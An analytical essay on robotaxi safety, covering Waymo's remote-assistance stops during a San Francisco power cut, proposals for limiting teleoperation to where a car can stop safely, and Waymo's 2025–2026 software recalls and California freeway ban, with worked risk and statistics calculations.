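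There is little evidence of injury so far. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference by August 2023, and Koopman and Widen accept that none definitively led to harm. The city has not published what happened to the patient whose ambulance came 40 minutes late. But a delay can worsen a patient's condition without anyone being able to prove it afterwards, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that the delays were harmless.

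### When stopping to ask is worth it

The argument for stopping is that it prevents crashes, and Waymo's crash record is good. Waymo told the senator in its letter that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This figure reflects the crashes that cautious stops prevent but not the ambulances they delay, so it can't show whether a given stop was worthwhile.

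The dark traffic light allows a rough comparison between the risk of crossing and the risk of a long stop. Suppose that a lit light the software mistakes for a dark one is red half the time, and that crossing it after stopping and looking leads to a serious crash once in 1,000 times. Suppose also that one long stop in 500 delays an emergency crew (close to the three documented cases among Waymo's 1,593 stops), and that one such delay in 100 causes serious harm.

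| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a light reported as dark is lit | 1 in 6 | 1 in 89,000 |
| Chance of serious harm if the car crosses without asking | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 178 million |
| Chance that a request leads to a long stop | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance of serious harm if the car asks and waits | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 200,000 |

On an ordinary day, asking a remote human is much safer than crossing without asking, and it would be safer even if every delayed emergency crew led to serious harm. During the power cut, crossing is much safer, and the two options would be about equal only if every crossing against a red light ended in a serious crash. The figures are invented, but both conclusions hold even if they change a lot. Waymo's rule was reasonable for the conditions it was written for, but the company kept it in force after those conditions changed.

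The same reasoning applies to other requests. A car that finds an odd object in its lane may gain a lot from a human's opinion, and one car waiting a few seconds causes little disruption. The disruption grows with the number of cars that ask at once, and no single car can observe that number. Zoox accounts for this by tracking how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, reducing the number of available robotaxis, adding staff or moving requests to another centre.

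### Remote help only where the car can stop without it

The connection to a remote human can also drop partway through a manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, by Brettin, Salem and colleagues, describes a car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD). The car calls a remote operator, but the connection drops while the operator is guiding it between the barriers. The automated driving system is then on its own in a place it was not designed to drive in, and it may hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

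Companies often present remote operation as a way for cars to drive outside their ODD. Brettin and colleagues see a contradiction in this, because the automated system that needs help is also the backup if remote operation fails. The backup works inside the ODD, but the car shouldn't need a remote driver there. They had already simulated the simplest alternative, braking in a straight line when a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city road, and judged it unsafe with a vehicle following behind.

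They therefore propose a separate ODD for remote operation, limited to places and conditions in which the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. A dedicated system would perform the manoeuvre. At the construction site, it would only need to stop somewhere acceptable, which is easier than driving through. The rule would cover remote assistance as well as remote driving. Its main advantage is that a company would no longer have to prove that the mobile network never fails, which is impossible.

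The drawback is that remote operators could not take a car everywhere. Somebody would also have to build the dedicated system, which is hardest to do for the places where the ordinary software fails. Brettin and colleagues concede that a car may cross the boundary without detecting it, and they allow exceptions, such as rescuing people after a natural disaster.

Their rule would probably not have prevented the trouble in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could and did stop at the dark junctions, but they had no limit on how long to wait in a traffic lane while their connection was working. Aurora has something like this limit for its lorries, which are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a remote specialist doesn't respond for any reason. A robotaxi could likewise cross or leave the junction and park if no answer came within, say, 30 seconds. It would have to move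 while still unsure about the light, though a right turn into a side street may need less certainty than driving straight across. Parking all 829 cars would have taken about five kilometres of kerb, spread over a third of the city.

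## Driving on when the car should have stopped: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Ten days before the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had recalled its software for roughly the opposite error. Its cars had stopped for school buses and then driven past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo filed four more recalls over the following year for cars that carried on when they should have stopped or stayed out:

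| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses |
| 26E026 | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for standing water, then drove into it |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going |
| Hand signals | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for a police officer |

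Waymo owns all these cars and fixes them by changing their software or where they drive. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same cars several times. Some press reports, including one that The Machine Record lists, gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, but that is the June figure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) both report 4,488, which Rivers takes to be the whole driverless fleet.

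### Making way for a school bus

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signal ends. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had detected the buses and were stopping or had already stopped. But Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. While a car waited, its software could determine that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

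The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, which began with a release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and the feature relies on those predictions. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. On 22 September, in the first case Waymo knows of, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out.

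The cars therefore identified the bus correctly but misjudged what it was going to do. A car can usually leave that doubt unresolved. If driving past a bus that is letting children off is 1,000 times as bad as holding up a bus for a moment, the car should move only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the bus is waiting for it. Flashing red lights make it very unlikely that the bus is waiting.

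Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. The cars no longer prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on, so a wrong prediction about the bus should no longer make them drive on. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It also said that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people. This lowers the risk, but a child who walks out from in front of the bus is hidden until the last moment. In the earlier example of a hidden pedestrian, a car could stop for someone who came out at a jog only if it was travelling at 14 km/h or less.

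### School buses after the update

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin and asked the company whether it would comply with the district's request and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but kept operating during school travel times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company believed its November update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

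Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall. By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened an investigation, the district had documented 23 cases in total (Education Week (2026)). The NTSB is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

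The update could have removed most of the problem even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, while the period after the update covers roughly nine months of school. If, for example, NHTSA had counted 40 incidents before the update and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven, even as the fleet grew. The update did not remove the whole problem, because incidents continued.

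Some of the later incidents may have other causes. The recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again. NHTSA also asked Waymo about cars that pass a bus while its stop arm is only starting to extend, when the car has to recognize an incomplete signal. In a case mentioned earlier, the car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, which no change to the car's priorities would prevent.

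Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations depend on a camera on the bus and someone acting on the recording, and schools were closed for part of that period.

### Closed ramps and closed lanes

The freeway recalls involve errors in perception itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at noticing closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the adjacent lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

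Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. A car with the second fault might have detected the cones and crossed the line anyway, for instance to avoid a lorry drifting towards it. The two faults need different repairs because the first is in the detector and the second is in the penalties that the planner assigns.

Cones are difficult for a detector that draws boxes around objects. Each cone is small, and the gap between two of them is wide enough for a car. Only the row as a whole means that the lane is closed, so a planner that receives just a list of cones can find a clear path between them.

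Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, but the version of the report that NHTSA received the next day had no finished remedy. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improves the recognition of construction zones, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, and makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down when uncertain also came out best for the dark patch.

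Waymo also changed how it handles planned road closures so that its cars rely less on reading the signs when they arrive. This matters because a layout that confuses one Waymo car is likely to confuse every Waymo car that follows, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, the next will probably get it right. Five Waymo cars drove into closures in Phoenix in a single day, and seven did so in the Bay Area.

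The entries started again in the autumn. Rivers reports that the November recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Three of the cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates those entries to 5 November, so the three on 9 November may be a separate group, or one of the dates may be wrong. The summer's update had not solved the problem, and Waymo does not yet have a final fix.

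The flood recall in May concerned an empty Waymo car that slowed down on 20 April when it met a flooded stretch it could not cross, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). The software could classify a lane as potentially impassable, slow down, and still drive into the water. Getting closer may not help the car judge the depth, because standing water looks much the same at ten centimetres deep as at a metre. If the car is still uncertain at the water's edge, it has to stop or turn round. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on where its cars drive and update their maps.

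### An officer out of sight

The second November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo car followed the officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car therefore most likely stopped when told to, lost sight of the officer, and moved off as if the instruction had ended.

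A self-driving car has to retain an instruction for longer than the few frames in which its tracker can keep track of someone it can't see. If an officer holds up a hand and then disappears behind a bus, the officer still expects traffic to wait, and a human driver would know that.

It is harder to say how long the instruction should last. A car that waited until it saw the officer again could be stuck for hours if the officer had left. It could reasonably treat the order as lapsed once it had a clear view of an empty junction or saw normal traffic moving through it. If it had neither sign, it could ask a remote assistant.

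Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. No repeat was known by early December, but four weeks is a short time to watch for a failure that happens only when police are directing traffic and the view is blocked at the wrong moment.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

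The department also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were running a traffic break, holding back all the lanes behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers. Software that has not learned what a traffic break is might treat the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, which it is usually allowed to overtake.

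By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway trips, and stressed that nobody had been hurt at the Highway 101 site. Its cars still serve city streets. The ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. At the end of November the company was still working on the remedy.

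The state did less to Waymo than it had done to Cruise in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In effect it shrank the cars' operational design domain, as Waymo itself had already done in April and May. This is a sensible response to an error when the company knows where it occurs but cannot yet fix it. The drawback is that Waymo's driverless cars can no longer show whether a fix works on the affected roads, so the company will have to rely more on simulation, closed courses and cars with a safety driver.

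### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo generally answers its critics by citing its crash record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Rivers gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95 per cent fewer.

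If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The choice of comparison drivers is open to dispute, but it would have to be badly wrong to cancel an 82 per cent difference. The record is a good reason to keep the cars on city streets, since many of their passengers would otherwise travel with a human driver.

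But the average is a poor measure of how the cars handle closed lanes or stopped school buses, because they spend so little time near them. Suppose such scenes make up one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 miles. Human drivers would have about 0.11 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous in these scenes, they would have about 1.1. Waymo's total would then rise from 194 to about 195, and the headline reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82.0 to 81.9 per cent.

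The absence of collisions in these scenes is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. Even if the cars were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, they would have about a one in three chance of getting through 27,000 miles without an injury crash. To be 95 per cent confident that they were no worse than human drivers, Waymo would need about 750,000 such miles without an injury crash. At the rate these scenes occur, that would take 7.5 billion miles of driving.

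The number of errors per encounter would be more informative. The 11 entries are a failure rate of about one in 450 if the cars met 5,000 closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, but one in 45,000 if they met 500,000. Every entry counts, whether or not anyone is working in the lane, so this rate becomes reliable much sooner than a crash rate. Waymo has used a measure of this kind. Before the company decided on the school bus recall, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass buses, and Waymo went ahead with the recall anyway.

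### Faulted for both errors

Waymo has now recalled its software because its cars kept going when they should have stopped. Earlier recalls by Cruise and Zoox were for unnecessary braking. A company therefore cannot satisfy regulators just by changing how readily its cars stop.

The school bus and closed-lane faults led to recalls even though Waymo reported no collisions from them, whereas the braking recalls involved collisions that injured motorcyclists and cyclists. One likely reason for this difference is that a needless stop is usually legal and harmless, while driving past an extended stop arm is always illegal. Children and road workers also rely on drivers to obey the signal, and have little protection if one does not.

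A company can vary its caution with the scene, as Waymo did in June when it made its cars slow down wherever they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down also carries a risk. Road crews sometimes leave cones on the shoulder after the work is finished. If a car slowed from 100 to 40 km/h for them in an open lane, traffic behind it would close at 60 km/h, and a driver 100 metres back would reach it in six seconds. If that driver were a motorcyclist who was slow to react, the crash would resemble those that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls. For now Waymo avoids having to choose between slowing down and driving on at these speeds by keeping its cars off freeways.
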